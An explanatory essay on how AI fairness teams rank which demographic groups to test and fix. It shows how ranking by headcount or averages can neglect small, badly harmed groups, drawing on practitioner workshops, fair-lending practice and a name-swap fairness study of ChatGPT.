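# Majoritarian bias in AI fairness work: when priority by numbers passes over small, badly harmed groups

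## How fairness work is ranked, and where group size enters

Fairness work in AI tries to find out whether a system serves or treats some groups of people worse than others, and to fix it if so. For instance, a face-analysis product may make more mistakes on women with dark skin, or a hiring tool may turn down qualified women more often than equally qualified men. The teams that look for such problems, many of them inside the companies that build the systems, cannot test every group or fix every fault they find, so they have to rank them. Group size often affects the ranking, sometimes by choice and sometimes through the statistics, and a small group that a system harms badly can end up behind a large group that it harms a little. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio, Egede and colleagues, 2022) called such rankings majoritarian, and putting larger groups before smaller, possibly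 more marginalised ones can be called majoritarian prioritisation.

### What an average conceals

Developers usually judge a system by an aggregate metric, meaning one number that summarises performance or fairness over everyone. The most familiar is accuracy, the share of cases that a system gets right. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) shows how such a metric can hide failure for a small group. In its example, a test set has 100 data points, 90 from one group and 10 from another. If each data point represents one person, a system that gets everyone in the larger group right and everyone in the smaller group wrong has an overall accuracy of 90%, but its accuracy for the smaller group is zero.

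A team can favor the larger group without intending to if it uses overall accuracy to guide its work. Overall accuracy is an average of the groups' accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the test set. If the larger group makes up 90% of the test set, a model that is always right for that group and always wrong for the smaller one has an overall accuracy of 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 0% = 90%. Raising the larger group's accuracy by ten points raises the overall figure by nine points, while the same gain for the smaller group raises it by one. The team therefore gets nine times the reward for improving accuracy for the larger group.

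The usual remedy is disaggregated evaluation, which measures a system's performance separately for each group. The best-known case that Barocas and colleagues discuss is Gender Shades, a 2018 study of three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. All three made more errors on women with darker skin than on women overall or on darker-skinned people overall. Women with darker skin are an intersectional group, meaning one that combines two or more attributes. Separate tables for gender and for skin tone would have understated how often the programs got their gender wrong.

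An average can even be exactly right while every group's figure is wrong, if the errors cancel out. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) makes this point about synthetic survey samples, in which a model's answers stand in for those of human respondents. If an estimate is 10 points too high for one half of the population and 10 points too low for the other, the overall figure is still correct.

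Results by group still need interpreting. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) shows that equal performance across groups is an unreliable sign of fairness when the data accurately reflect a society where the groups' circumstances already differ. Error rates also don't measure how much harm each error does. If a face scanner controls entry to an office, a false rejection can keep an employee from doing their job, while a false acceptance can lead to theft from the employer. A team needs some view of these consequences before it can rank one performance gap above another.

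### Why nobody tests everything

Testing group by group quickly becomes a lot of work. Five factors such as age, gender, race, disability and first language, with four categories each, make 20 groups if a team takes the factors one at a time and 1,024 if it combines all five. Each group needs enough data, with labels that record who belongs to it. Such data are often missing. Gender Shades found that women with darker skin made up 7.4% of one existing set of face images and 4.4% of another. It used a new set, built from the websites of six national parliaments.

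Collecting fresh data directly from people is the most flexible way to cover rare and intersectional groups. Barocas and colleagues add that it is also by far the slowest and most expensive, and that perhaps only teams with extensive resources can afford it. It puts a further burden on people who are already disadvantaged, because they have to supply the data. These difficulties help explain why most well-known evaluations cover only a handful of salient groups.

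Sampling error also works against small groups. Suppose a system fails 10% of the people tested from some group. If 3,000 were tested, a standard 95% confidence interval puts the true failure rate between about 9% and 11%. If 30 were tested, the interval runs from roughly 4% to 26%, so the problem could be minor or severe. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* also uses thirty respondents as an example of a group too small to support a strong claim in either direction. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) considers a workaround for speech data, which is to merge thinly represented groups into an "other" category big enough to give a significant result. The category's average can then hide a fault that affects only one of the merged groups.

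Money and staff are also scarce or assigned to other work. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing models, and 248 later sources, most of them from outside evaluators. They scored each from 0 (no evaluation reported) to 3 (a detailed evaluation). Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. Selection explains part of this gap, because the researchers found the outside work by searching for social impact evaluations. The scores also cover only what companies publish, and a company can run tests without publishing them.

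The ten interviews with developers give better evidence of motive. One participant told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often run only if they help product adoption, affect business metrics, or "if regulation forces us". Another cited a lack of research staff. Reporting on bias declined across successive releases from several large developers, though the quarterly averages fluctuate considerably and rose again in the third quarter of 2025.

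Official guidance tells teams to rank groups but not how to do it. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard (2022) requires product teams to "identify and prioritize demographic groups" that may get a worse service, including groups defined by a combination of factors, but gives no formula. The accompanying Impact Assessment Guide (Microsoft, 2022) makes prioritising the last of three steps and also leaves the method to the team. Under the Standard, teams then document any minimum level of performance they are aiming for and the largest gap between groups they will accept, and check the system against both. These targets do not depend on a group's size, but teams check them only for the groups they have identified and prioritised.

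### Counting heads and adding up harm

A team that wants a formula can use headcount, severity per person, or total harm. Headcount is the number of people a harm affects. Severity per person is how bad the harm is for each of them. Total harm is headcount multiplied by severity per person.

An invented example shows how far apart these can pull. A product has a million users and harms two groups of them. Group A has 300,000 users, and each suffers 1 point of harm on some agreed scale: the bother, say, of having to repeat a request. Group B has 2,000 users, and each suffers 100 points, perhaps because the system wrongly stops a benefit payment. Suppose also that the team knows how to repair both faults, at equal cost, and that the repairs are not equally good. The one for A would remove 10% of A's harm and the one for B would remove 90% of B's. (Work done to reduce a known harm or performance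 gap goes by the name of mitigation.)

| What the team ranks by | Group A | Group B | Who comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 300,000 people | 2,000 people | A |
| Severity per person | 1 point | 100 points | B |
| Total harm | 300,000 points | 200,000 points | A |
| Harm that the repair removes | 30,000 points | 180,000 points | B |
| Total harm, if B's severity is 200 | 300,000 points | 400,000 points | B |

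Headcount and total harm are easy to confuse here because both rank A first. If B's harm were twice as severe, B would rank first by total harm. A team that ranks by headcount would still put A first, however severe B's harm was.

The fourth row matters most to a team with a budget, because total harm measures the size of a problem, while a budget pays for reductions in it. B's repair removes six times as much harm as A's. This result comes from simple addition, with no extra weight for small groups or people who are worse off. B's repair would keep its advantage until it cost six times as much as A's. If A's repair took 10 weeks of engineering and B's took 60, each would remove 3,000 points per week of work. A sixfold difference in cost is plausible because data on rare groups can be expensive. Benefit per unit of effort can also favour the large group. If the two percentages were swapped,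 A's repair would remove 270,000 points and B's would remove 20,000.

### A number nobody has measured

The ranking by total harm flips when B's severity passes 150 points, because 2,000 × 150 = 300,000. So the team has to know whether a wrongly stopped payment is more or less than 150 times as bad as repeating a request, and probably no one could answer that credibly. The ranking by benefit is less sensitive to the severity figure here, since B's repair stays ahead as long as B's severity is above about 17 points, but it still needs one.

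NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), from the US standards institute, treats risk as a function of how large a harm would be and how likely it is, and asks organisations to direct scarce resources by the assessed level of risk. It also says that there is no consensus on robust ways to measure risk, and that a measure may fail to account for differences between affected groups. The text is part of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which the institute is now revising. A White House plan of July 2025 instructed the institute to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, among other things.

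In practice, people supply the numbers by judgement. *Calculating Magnitude of Each Specific Harm/Benefit*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US policy organisation, proposes that users score a harm's severity and likelihood, for example on a numbered scale like those used in surveys, and multiply the two. Such scales can understate large differences. On a scale of one to five, a harm 100 times as severe as another can get a severity score at most five times as high. Microsoft's *Foundations of assessing harm*, by contrast, describes its method as qualitative.

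MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* includes a published severity scale. The tracker uses a language model to rate reported incidents in 13 categories of harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. The ratings apply to whole incidents, so they do not give a severity per person. They also miss diffuse harms that build up over many events. This could hurt the large group in the example, because 300,000 small annoyances may never produce an incident report.

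Ranking harms by likelihood can indirectly bring group size into the ranking. Microsoft's *Identify potential harms*, a training page for developers, recommends ranking harms by how likely they are and how much impact they would have, and says the result "can be subjective". Its example is a cooking assistant that might give wrong cooking times, which could make people ill, or supply a recipe for a lethal poison. The poison recipe is the worse harm, but the wrong cooking times would probably come up far more often.

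When the recipe is applied to groups A and B, the chance that a user picked at random suffers the harm is 30% for A's harm and 0.2% for B's. Multiplying by severity gives 0.3 points for A and 0.2 for B, which is each group's total harm divided by a million users. For a person in group B, though, the likelihood of B's harm is 100%. A team that rates B's harm "very unlikely" has recorded how few people belong to B, though it may well think the rating describes the harm itself.

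### The case for counting people

None of this makes it wrong to care about numbers. The argument for counting is that each person matters equally and budgets are finite, so helping more people is, other things equal, better than helping fewer. As the philosopher Parfit (1978) wrote in *Innumerate ethics*, "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." Ignoring numbers would mean treating the three-hundred-thousandth person as if they added nothing.

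Ranking by severity alone would put a single user with 101 points of harm ahead of all 2,000 users in group B, who have 100 points each, and hardly anyone would defend that order. Counting the people affected also gives a team some protection against its own favouritism, because a group with an ally inside the company has to show how many people it represents.

But Parfit's argument supports ranking by headcount only where everyone stands to lose about the same amount. If 300,000 people in one group and 2,000 in another all face the same harm, equal concern for each person plainly favours the 300,000. When the harms differ, equal concern means giving the same weight to the same amount of harm, whoever suffers it. That supports ranking by total harm or, better, by the harm that a repair would remove. Headcount treats losing a benefit payment and having to repeat a request as equal. The United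 Nations' rule on severe harms bears directly on a further dispute, which is whether a great many small harms can ever outweigh a grave one.

### Small groups and marginalised groups

A marginalised group is one already at a social disadvantage, whatever its size. Microsoft's Impact Assessment Guide defines the term by whether people may have an atypical or unfair experience when developers ignore their needs and context. Its examples include indigenous peoples and religious minorities, but also children and the elderly, who are numerous almost everywhere. Elsewhere, the guide lists women, who are about half the population, as a group that an automated hiring system might disadvantage.

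Small groups can also be powerful. A report on minorities for the United Nations (1993) cites apartheid South Africa, where an intolerant minority denied the majority equality. *Who Are Minorities?*, guidance from the UN's staff college (UNSSC), looks at access to power and vulnerability to exclusion when considering who needs protection, and reserves minority protection for non-dominant groups. A team that moved the smallest groups to the top of its list would therefore sometimes help people who need no help, and putting marginalised groups first can mean starting with the largest group.

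Finally, *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) points out that a group can look small in a dataset but be large in the population, and that datasets tend to underrepresent disadvantaged groups. A headcount from such data will therefore be too low for many of the people fairness work is meant to protect. If group B really had 4,000 users instead of 2,000, its total harm would be 400,000 points and it would have ranked first.

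## How product teams chose which groups to test

Product teams rarely have figures as tidy as those for groups A and B. Madaio and colleagues worked with 33 people from ten teams at three unnamed technology companies to see how practitioners rank groups without such figures. The teams were building products for tasks such as text prediction, meeting summaries and fraud detection.

The researchers first interviewed a product manager from each team for 30 to 60 minutes. Seven of the ten teams then took part in two 90-minute workshops, two to six weeks apart, and designed a disaggregated evaluation of their own product. Each team had to say what good performance meant, where people would use the product, whom it was most likely to serve badly, what data a test would need, and how to judge the results. To identify the people it might serve badly, each team listed the product's expected users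 and anyone else their use could directly affect. It then chose relevant factors, such as age, and groups within each factor, such as under-18s and over-65s.

Every team listed far more people than one evaluation could cover, so the researchers asked the teams how they would set priorities. This question caused more back-and-forth than any other part of the workshops, and participants agreed on little. Some wanted to start with the groups that seemed to suffer the most severe harm. Others considered how easily the team could get data or fix the problem, the damage to the company's image, or the needs of customers and markets. Madaio and colleagues think all four grounds may compound existing inequities.

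The study is better evidence of how practitioners reason than of what they do, because the workshops only covered designing an evaluation. Six of the seven teams worked on language products. The researchers recruited partly through message boards about AI fairness, so the participants probably cared more about the subject than most of their colleagues did.

### Severity multiplied by users

Some teams said they could not measure severity directly and would have to go by how bad a harm seemed to them. An applied scientist working on text prediction then suggested they would need to "kind of multiply" the harm by the estimated percentage of users in the affected group. For a product with a fixed number of users, this produces the same ranking as total harm would.

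A product manager on a meeting-summary team asked how a team should measure and balance "a very severe problem for a small group of users" and a less severe problem for a large group. Multiplying severity by group size doesn't answer this, because assigning the severity scores already requires deciding how many times worse one problem is than the other.

Madaio and colleagues warned that this kind of scoring might end up majoritarian. They present this as a risk and do not describe a particular small group that lost priority because of it. How serious the risk is depends a good deal on the severity scale. With an open-ended scale, a small group can still come first if its harm is bad enough, as group B did at 200 points.

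A short severity scale can make it impossible for a small, badly harmed group to rank above a much larger, mildly harmed one. Suppose a team scores severity as 1, 2 or 3 and multiplies the score by the percentage of users affected. A group with 2% of users and the worst possible harm gets 6 points, while a group with 10% of users and the mildest harm gets 10. No group can outrank another that is more than three times its size, however badly its members are harmed. The applied scientist's team described harms as "high" or "medium", and it would be natural to turn such words into scores like these.

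Counting users also leaves people out. If someone gives up on a text prediction tool because it keeps getting their dialect wrong, they are no longer counted as a user, and their group looks smaller because the tool works badly for them. Other people are affected without choosing the product. When one employee turns on automatic meeting summaries, the software also summarises what everyone else said, and it may do so badly for those with an unfamiliar accent.

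The applied scientist also wanted to take account of the "accumulated harm" to a group, which can mean two things. Harm can build up over time for one person who sees the same demeaning suggestion every day, which raises the severity per person and moves a small group up the list. Harm also adds up across people, which favours large groups. *AI Fairness Checklist*, which accompanies a 2020 paper by Madaio and three co-authors, states that comparatively mild harms can become extremely burdensome when they accumulate, an effect that a team will miss if it rates the severity of a single bad suggestion.

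### What is easy to test or fix

Some participants would have started with groups for which they already had data or contacts. A product manager whose team analysed résumés gave the highest priority to people who dictate their résumés, because the team was already working with an accessibility group. Here, convenience helped people who are probably a small share of users and whom developers often overlook.

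Three of the seven teams also considered how easy a problem would be to fix. A product manager on the text prediction team recalled that the team had dealt with British English quickly. But Madaio and colleagues observe that speakers of British English are unlikely to get especially bad performance, and that neither AI systems nor society tends to marginalise them. The manager grappled with this later in the workshop.

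Ease of repair deserves some weight. If the British English fix took an afternoon, refusing to make it would have helped nobody. But ranking repairs by ease alone is a problem, because an easy repair may do very little good. Ease also depends on past investment. Teams that lacked data thought of asking their own colleagues for it, and the applied scientist pointed out that such data would cover only "people who type like us". Groups that resemble the staff therefore remain easier to test than others.

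Teams also said that their leaders would not pay for an evaluation without evidence that a product was harming some group, but the teams needed the evaluation to get that evidence. Large groups are more likely to avoid this problem because data collected for another purpose may include enough of their members. A general sample of 1,000 users would include only about two people from a group that makes up 0.2% of users.

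### What would look bad

The same text prediction team's discussions show that the choice of criterion can change which group gets priority. When members discussed ease, British English came up as a problem they could fix quickly. When they discussed publicity, the applied scientist asked how much poor service for British English speakers would hurt the company's image, and suggested that speakers of African-American English belonged in a higher category for both publicity and severity. Neither argument mentioned how many people spoke each variety.

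Fear of bad publicity can help a small group, because one screenshot of a chatbot insulting a religious minority can embarrass a company however small the minority is. A developer on a chatbot team wanted to find offensive replies before users posted them and the posts went viral. But as Madaio and colleagues point out, this approach favours groups that use social media and can get attention there. It also favours visible harms over those that leave people nothing to post, such as a system ranking a job applicant too low.

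Several participants chose groups to test based on earlier scandals, such as Amazon's recruiting tool, which discriminated against women, who are about half the population. Similar products often fail in similar ways, so past scandals are a reasonable place to start, but they only help a team find groups whose mistreatment someone has already exposed. The applied scientist called this approach "reflexive and reactive".

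### Customers and market tiers

A member of the fraud detection team said that if an organisation talks only about business performance, a project will prioritise the groups that matter most to the business. This team's customers were companies that run money-transfer platforms. Those who wanted to catch fraud pushed for the strictest possible model, but the commercial side did not want to flag almost every client, and the team eventually gave in to the commercial side. This probably prevented some honest people's payments from being blocked. But nobody had consulted the people whose payments the system might block, and the dispute was about overall performance, so it did not address whether false alarms affected some groups more than others.

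Participants on almost every team said their organisations used market tiers, which set the order in which a product launches across languages or regions. A manager on the text prediction team explained that language features usually started with English in the United States and Canada and then moved through tier 1, tier 2 and tier 3 languages, mostly according to business opportunity. Participants reported launches that seemed to follow the market and not to depend on any disaggregated evaluation, although launching in stages could in theory help fairness work by letting a team study one place at a time and learn from it.

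The same manager worried that if the product makes people more productive and speakers of a tier 3 language get it two years late, they will fall further behind people who were already ahead. An evaluation that covers only the languages in which the product is already sold would not detect this gap, because it compares people who have the product only with one another.

Customer value differs from headcount. A language with 5 million well-paid speakers can easily be worth more to a software company than one with 80 million poor speakers, and a team that prioritises revenue would then neglect the larger group. Madaio and colleagues cite leaked documents showing that Facebook's system for detecting hate speech failed disproportionately in languages other than English. Most of the world's people do not speak English, so prioritising by numbers would have given those languages a stronger claim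 to the company's attention. Majoritarian and commercial prioritisation can both put marginalised groups last, but the remedy for one may worsen the other, and giving less weight to numbers would not help the 80 million poor speakers.

### Ranking without numbers

Madaio and colleagues also object to the idea behind the multiplication, arguing that AI systems affect many kinds of people in complex, messy ways and that treating harms as quantities to compare with benefits misrepresents this. The objection has some force, because being misgendered by a chatbot and being turned down for a job do not seem to be different amounts of the same thing. Usage figures are also easy to get, unlike severity figures, so a formula that needs both will tend to rely on usage.

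A team that refuses to quantify still ranks groups. If it has listed 20 groups and has time to test only three, it puts those three ahead of the other 17, even if nobody writes down a score. Its choices can also imply numbers that it never discussed. Suppose a team can repair either a mild fault that affects 50,000 people or a grave one that affects 500, at the same cost and equally well. If it wants to remove as much harm as possible and picks the mild fault, it has in effect judged the grave harm to be no more than 100 times as bad. Writing out the arithmetic can show the team that it finds this judgement absurd.

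The workshops also suggest that if a team drops severity estimates because they are too rough, it may be left ranking groups by ease, publicity or customer value. It can use these criteria without asking how badly anyone suffers.

The objection works better against trusting a single score. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) recommends being explicit about what a measure captures and what it leaves out, so that teams can weigh trade-offs and defend their choices. For severity, a team could do this by using a range. Suppose the people judging group B's harm can say only that it is between 50 and 500 times as bad as group A's. The ranking by total harm flips at 150, inside the range, so the team cannot rely on it. The ranking by how much harm a repair removes flips at about 17, well below the range, so even this rough estimate is enough for the team to repair B's fault first.

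### Prevalence, severity and distribution

Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement of (Un)fairness for Generative AI*, offer a more systematic way to think about priorities. They start from a principle called fair equality of chances. It separates factors that can justify different treatment, such as whether someone pays for a subscription, from morally arbitrary ones, such as race. The system is fair if people who are alike in the justifying factors face the same distribution of harms and benefits, whatever their arbitrary characteristics. In symbols,

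F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d),

where F is the distribution of the harm or benefit b, d stands for the justifying factors, and s and s′ are any two groups defined by arbitrary ones. The authors add that the two kinds of factor can overlap in practice. A paid subscription may look like a fair reason for better service and still shut out poorer users.

A gap that affects 200 people violates this condition just as much as one that affects 2 million. Group size can matter only later, when evaluators choose which possible violations to look for. Truong and colleagues accept that evaluators must choose, because generative systems have endless possible uses and nobody can evaluate every plausible fairness problem. They ask evaluators to consider at least how prevalent a harm is in practice, how severe it is for the people affected, and how its effects are distributed across populations. They also ask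 evaluators to draw on data, experts and the affected people where possible.

This improves on multiplying severity by the number of users because it makes distribution a separate consideration, so a team has to notice when a harm falls almost entirely on one group. But as with likelihood, group size still affects priority if the team measures "prevalence" as the share of all users affected instead of the share of the group's own members.

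Truong and colleagues give no rule for combining the three considerations. In their example of a medical system, they would put biases that could lead to misdiagnosis in under-served communities ahead of variations in style or formatting. Hardly anyone would disagree, since a misdiagnosis is much worse than an awkward layout and falls on people who are already badly served. The meeting-summary manager's choice between groups A and B is harder because prevalence among all users favours A, while severity favours B. Two careful teams could follow the advice and choose different groups.

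There is a case for leaving this open, because a fixed formula would have to suit both a shopping assistant and a medical system. Truong and colleagues argue throughout that fairness measures go wrong when evaluators ignore context. They point out that a general-purpose chatbot might acceptably produce offensive content 1% of the time, while the same rate in a mental health service could be reason enough not to release it. A threshold like this can settle some cases without any ranking, because a team that finds a harm above it has to fix the problem or hold the product back. But it does not help a team decide which groups to test first, and without a rule for this, a team under commercial pressure can justify nearly any order.

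### Asking the people affected

Truong and colleagues want affected people involved partly because those people may judge a harm's severity differently from outside observers. Many workshop participants wanted this too. One product manager said the team needed people with expertise or lived experience to understand harms to non-binary people, and that the same could apply to speakers of under-represented dialects. Yet the teams usually heard only from customers and users, often when they wanted feedback on a product. For other groups, participants suggested relying on their team members' own backgrounds. Madaio and colleagues consider this a poor substitute because AI teams tend to be homogeneous.

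Consulting users can bring back the bias it is meant to correct. If a team surveys a representative sample of 500 users, it can expect about 150 people from group A and one from group B. Any average of their answers will mostly reflect A's experience, and B's one member may not be typical of B. Madaio's checklist suggests that teams consider oversampling smaller groups when they collect data, while taking care not to overburden them. To judge severity, a team could likewise ask 50 people from each group how the fault affects them and keep the two sets of answers separate.

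Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of practitioners and found that many companies struggle to recruit users from particular groups, especially marginalised communities. Limits on collecting demographic data and the work of reaching the right people both make recruitment harder. Even research on this subject can attract an unusual sample. Of the 18 participants in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), 11 had master's degrees and one had less than a high school education.

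Even good consultation would not settle how to weigh one group's harm against the other's. People in group B can explain what it is like to have a benefit payment wrongly stopped and how long it takes to recover. But neither they nor the people in group A have special authority on how many repeated requests by people in A would be equally bad. Asking the general public isn't an obvious solution either. Deng and colleagues describe a survey in which AI practitioners were more likely to put fairness ahead of performance, while the public leaned towards safety and privacy. The team, or someone above it, still has to make the comparison. Documenting priorities and trade-offs, as the checklist advises, at least lets others see how they made it.

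### Whether practice has changed

Companies test for fairness more routinely than they did at the time of the workshops. In the earlier studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, many practitioners had never tested for fairness. Those who had tested often did so because of a public incident or one motivated colleague. Studies published after 2023 more often describe established procedures, and some describe teams that consider effects on marginalised communities while they are still deciding what to build. But more than 120 of the 161 papers in the review also report that companies often do not give responsible AI work priority over other development. The evidence is also limited because only nine of the papers included participants from Asia.

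Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 practitioners with experience across 23 countries and found that fairness often gave way to model performance, deadlines and missing product features. Smith, Burke and Fiesler (2025), in *Pragmatic Fairness*, interviewed 21 specialists from universities and industry and describe business constraints that shape how companies evaluate fairness. Both studies deal more with whether fairness work gets done than with which groups come first, but they suggest that teams still face the shortage of time and money that forces them to rank groups.

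Judging severity has become part of some people's jobs. One of the four industry practitioners in the second study of *Who Does What in AI Auditing* (2026) was a risk and compliance lead who classifies reported failures by severity. Assigning this work to someone is probably better than leaving it to whoever speaks up in a meeting, but the ratings come from inside the organisation and cover only reported failures.

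Generative AI has also made measurement harder. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025) reports interviews with 12 practitioners who test language model systems for harms such as stereotyping. They wanted to use publicly available tests but often could not. Deng and colleagues add that it is often unclear which groups a generative system affects, which makes it difficult even to list the groups a team would then rank.

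The teams in the workshops had no legal duty to run these evaluations, and Madaio and colleagues called for research on organisations that require them. US lenders are a close match, because the law has banned discrimination in credit for about 50 years and regulators inspect lenders' practices. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 people who work in or around the industry. Every interviewee at a regulated lender described a dedicated fair lending team, and nearly all of these lenders expected to test their models for discrimination. Several interviewees doubted that this work would happen without regulation.

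Yet lenders with a duty to test have not covered every group the law protects. One engineer told Black and colleagues that tests of credit models mostly looked at race and sex, and that firms had little interest in working out how to test for other protected characteristics because regulators seemed satisfied. Lenders also lacked data for some tests. Regulators accept a method that estimates a person's race from their surname and address, but lenders have no comparable method for disability. Group size does little to explain this gap, since disabled people are a large group. Even when a test finds a disparity, the business side can decide that a fairer model is not worth its cost.

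Regulators' expectations can also change. After the interviews, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which helps enforce fair lending law, removed from its rules the liability for practices that have an unjustified unequal effect but no intent to discriminate. Courts have consistently held that the underlying statute still prohibits such practices. But the interviewees said they worried more about inspections than lawsuits, so some lenders may now see less reason to test even for race and sex.

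## Which groups chatbot fairness tests cover

Chatbot developers have concentrated on much the same characteristics as the lenders. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tested their company's chatbot, ChatGPT, for gender and race bias. They call the study the first large-scale fairness evaluation based on real chats. Most earlier fairness research looked at people being judged by a system, such as borrowers or job applicants. Eloundou and colleagues studied fairness to the person typing instead, reasoning that people may use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's.

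The test relied on first names. ChatGPT can store a user's name between conversations, and at the time of the paper it had access to the name in about 15% of chats. Social scientists have long used names to study discrimination. In a well-known 2004 experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent out fictitious applications for thousands of jobs, and applications with names like Emily and Greg got 50% more callbacks than those with names like Lakisha and Jamal.

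### How the name test works

Eloundou and colleagues started with about 11.4 million real prompts, each the first message of a conversation. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o matched about 30% of them to one of 66 common tasks, such as writing a cover letter or recommending restaurants. The researchers kept up to 20,000 prompts per task and added a random sample of 100,000 from all chats, which gave them 1.1 million prompts.

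The researchers then had the chatbot answer these prompts again, each time as if the user had a particular name. For gender, they used 30 names from US Social Security records. For race, they used another 320 names representing Asian, Black, Hispanic and White women and men. They compared races only within the same gender, for example comparing answers for Black women's names with answers for White women's names.

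GPT-4o also judged the answers. The researchers gave it a prompt and two answers without indicating which name had produced which. They asked whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype and, if so, which answer would have to go to the woman and which to the man. In an earlier version, they told the model who got which answer, and it labeled nearly every difference harmful, often even after they swapped the labels.

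Stereotyped pairs can also come up by chance. Suppose users ask for project ideas for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If half the answers to women and half the answers to men are about teaching, a random pair has a 25% chance of giving the woman teaching and the man engineering. It also has a 25% chance of doing the reverse. The name has made no difference, so the researchers subtract one from the other:

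net rate = P(stereotyped pair) − P(reversed pair)

Here the net rate is zero. If 70% of the answers to women and 40% of the answers to men were about teaching, and the judge counted every mismatched pair, the net rate would be 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.30, which is the gap between 70% and 40%. So a net rate of 0.1% means that changing the name shifts the answers slightly towards the stereotype, not that one user in 1,000 got a harmful answer.

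### Low rates and an uneven judge

On randomly chosen prompts, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for all six models. Eloundou and colleagues also found no statistically significant differences by gender or race in the quality of the answers, such as their accuracy and clarity.

Results on some tasks were much worse than the average. When users asked for a story, the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had a net rate above 2%, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. An overall rate would have hidden this, but the researchers reported each task separately, much as a disaggregated evaluation does for groups.

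They also compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards a model for preferred answers. Across 19 tasks, gender biases were roughly 3 to 12 times smaller after this stage. This is good evidence that developers can reduce a bias once they measure it.

Rates for race were generally lower than for gender, except in travel, where a chatbot might, for example, recommend an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name. But the judge, GPT-4o, was also less reliable on race. The researchers checked its ratings against those of a diverse pool of people, using about 50 pairs of answers for gender and a similar exercise for each racial comparison. A correlation of 1 means that GPT-4o's ratings rose and fell exactly in line with people's, and 0 means no relationship.

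| Comparison | Correlation with human ratings | Same direction as human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90% |
| Asian and White | 0.75 | 68% |
| Black and White | 0.67 | 74% |
| Hispanic and White | 0.34 | 42% |

The right-hand column exaggerates the disagreement, because many pairs had ratings close to zero, where the direction means little. But a low stereotype rate for Hispanic names is still weaker evidence than a low rate for women's names. Eloundou and colleagues tried judges from other developers and concluded that none agreed substantially better with people. On the Hispanic comparison, however, the largest Llama model they tried reached 0.69, about twice GPT-4o's figure. The sample was small, but a team that cared most about Hispanic users might reasonably have picked a different judge.

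Hispanic people are about a fifth of the US population, so group size doesn't explain this weakness. Even a large group can be included in fairness tests but tested poorly.

### Where group size enters

The researchers generated answers for two random names per group on each prompt, regardless of the group's size, and reported the comparisons separately, so the score is not majoritarian. This is a strength of the method. Generating answers also removes one of the usual excuses for leaving small groups out, because researchers can produce as many as they need for a name instead of waiting for enough real users who have it.

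A group's size still affects how many of its prompts are in the test. The prompts came from subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, a paid version, who wrote in English in late 2023 and the first days of 2024. If a group made up 0.1% of those subscribers and wrote as often as everyone else, a random sample of 100,000 prompts would contain about 100 from that group. The test therefore measures how a chatbot treats a Black woman's name across the questions that all subscribers ask. If a small group often asks about matters that concern few others, such as its own religious law or a rare illness, the answers barely affect the result.

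Eloundou and colleagues chose to test binary gender and four races because people's names are commonly associated with them. That criterion favours large groups, since researchers can link a name to a group statistically only if many people have that name.

### People a name does not identify

The name Ashley doesn't show whether a person is blind or uses a wheelchair, so swapping names can't test how a chatbot treats disabled people, however large that group is. The method can't show how it treats veterans or people on low incomes either, and the researchers list both among the groups they left out. The study also left out non-binary people, because it sorted names only into male and female.

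Many members of small ethnic groups have the same first names as the majority, so swapping names can't test how a chatbot treats them. Others have distinctive names but are grouped into a broad category. If the 320 names were evenly divided, each combination of race and gender had 40. One name from a small Asian community would then supply 2.5% of the answers for its category, and a chatbot could insult everyone with that name without changing the Asian average much.

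Tests that use names can also cover some groups that the study didn't. Language models associate names with religion and age to varying extents, and Eloundou and colleagues cite work that found bias against Muslim names in several models. In a related survey, Muslim participants listed their names among the main reasons a language model might judge them unfairly.

A more serious limit is that the test changes the name but keeps the prompt the same. Real groups also differ in how they write and what they ask about. If a chatbot misunderstands a dialect half the time, it will do so as often for an Emily as for a Lakisha, and the name test will show no bias. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge this and cite Poole-Dayan and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 gave less accurate answers to users with weaker English or less education.

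The method used in that research could help fill some of these gaps. ChatGPT lets users write a short profile of themselves, and in part of the study the researchers used this feature with profiles that gave only a name. They note that a profile could also mention a disability, a religion or a sexual orientation. A developer could therefore run almost the same test on many small groups, though it would only cover people who tell the chatbot about themselves.

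### What a tenth of a percentage point can hide

An average can hide harm to more people for a chatbot than for most products because a chatbot has so many users. If a chatbot has a billion users, a group that makes up 0.1% of them is a million people. If the chatbot works for everyone and an update then makes it useless for this group, the share of users it works for falls only from 100% to 99.9%.

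An update like this can even raise the average. Say the chatbot worked for 95% of users in every group, and the update cuts that to zero for the million but raises it to 95.2% for everyone else. The new average is 0.999 × 95.2% = 95.1%, slightly higher than before. A team that looked only at the average would release the update, and the decision would be defensible by headcount, because almost 2 million other people gained a working chatbot and 950,000 lost one. Whether the trade was worth making depends on how much those gains and losses mattered to the people affected, which the average doesn't measure.

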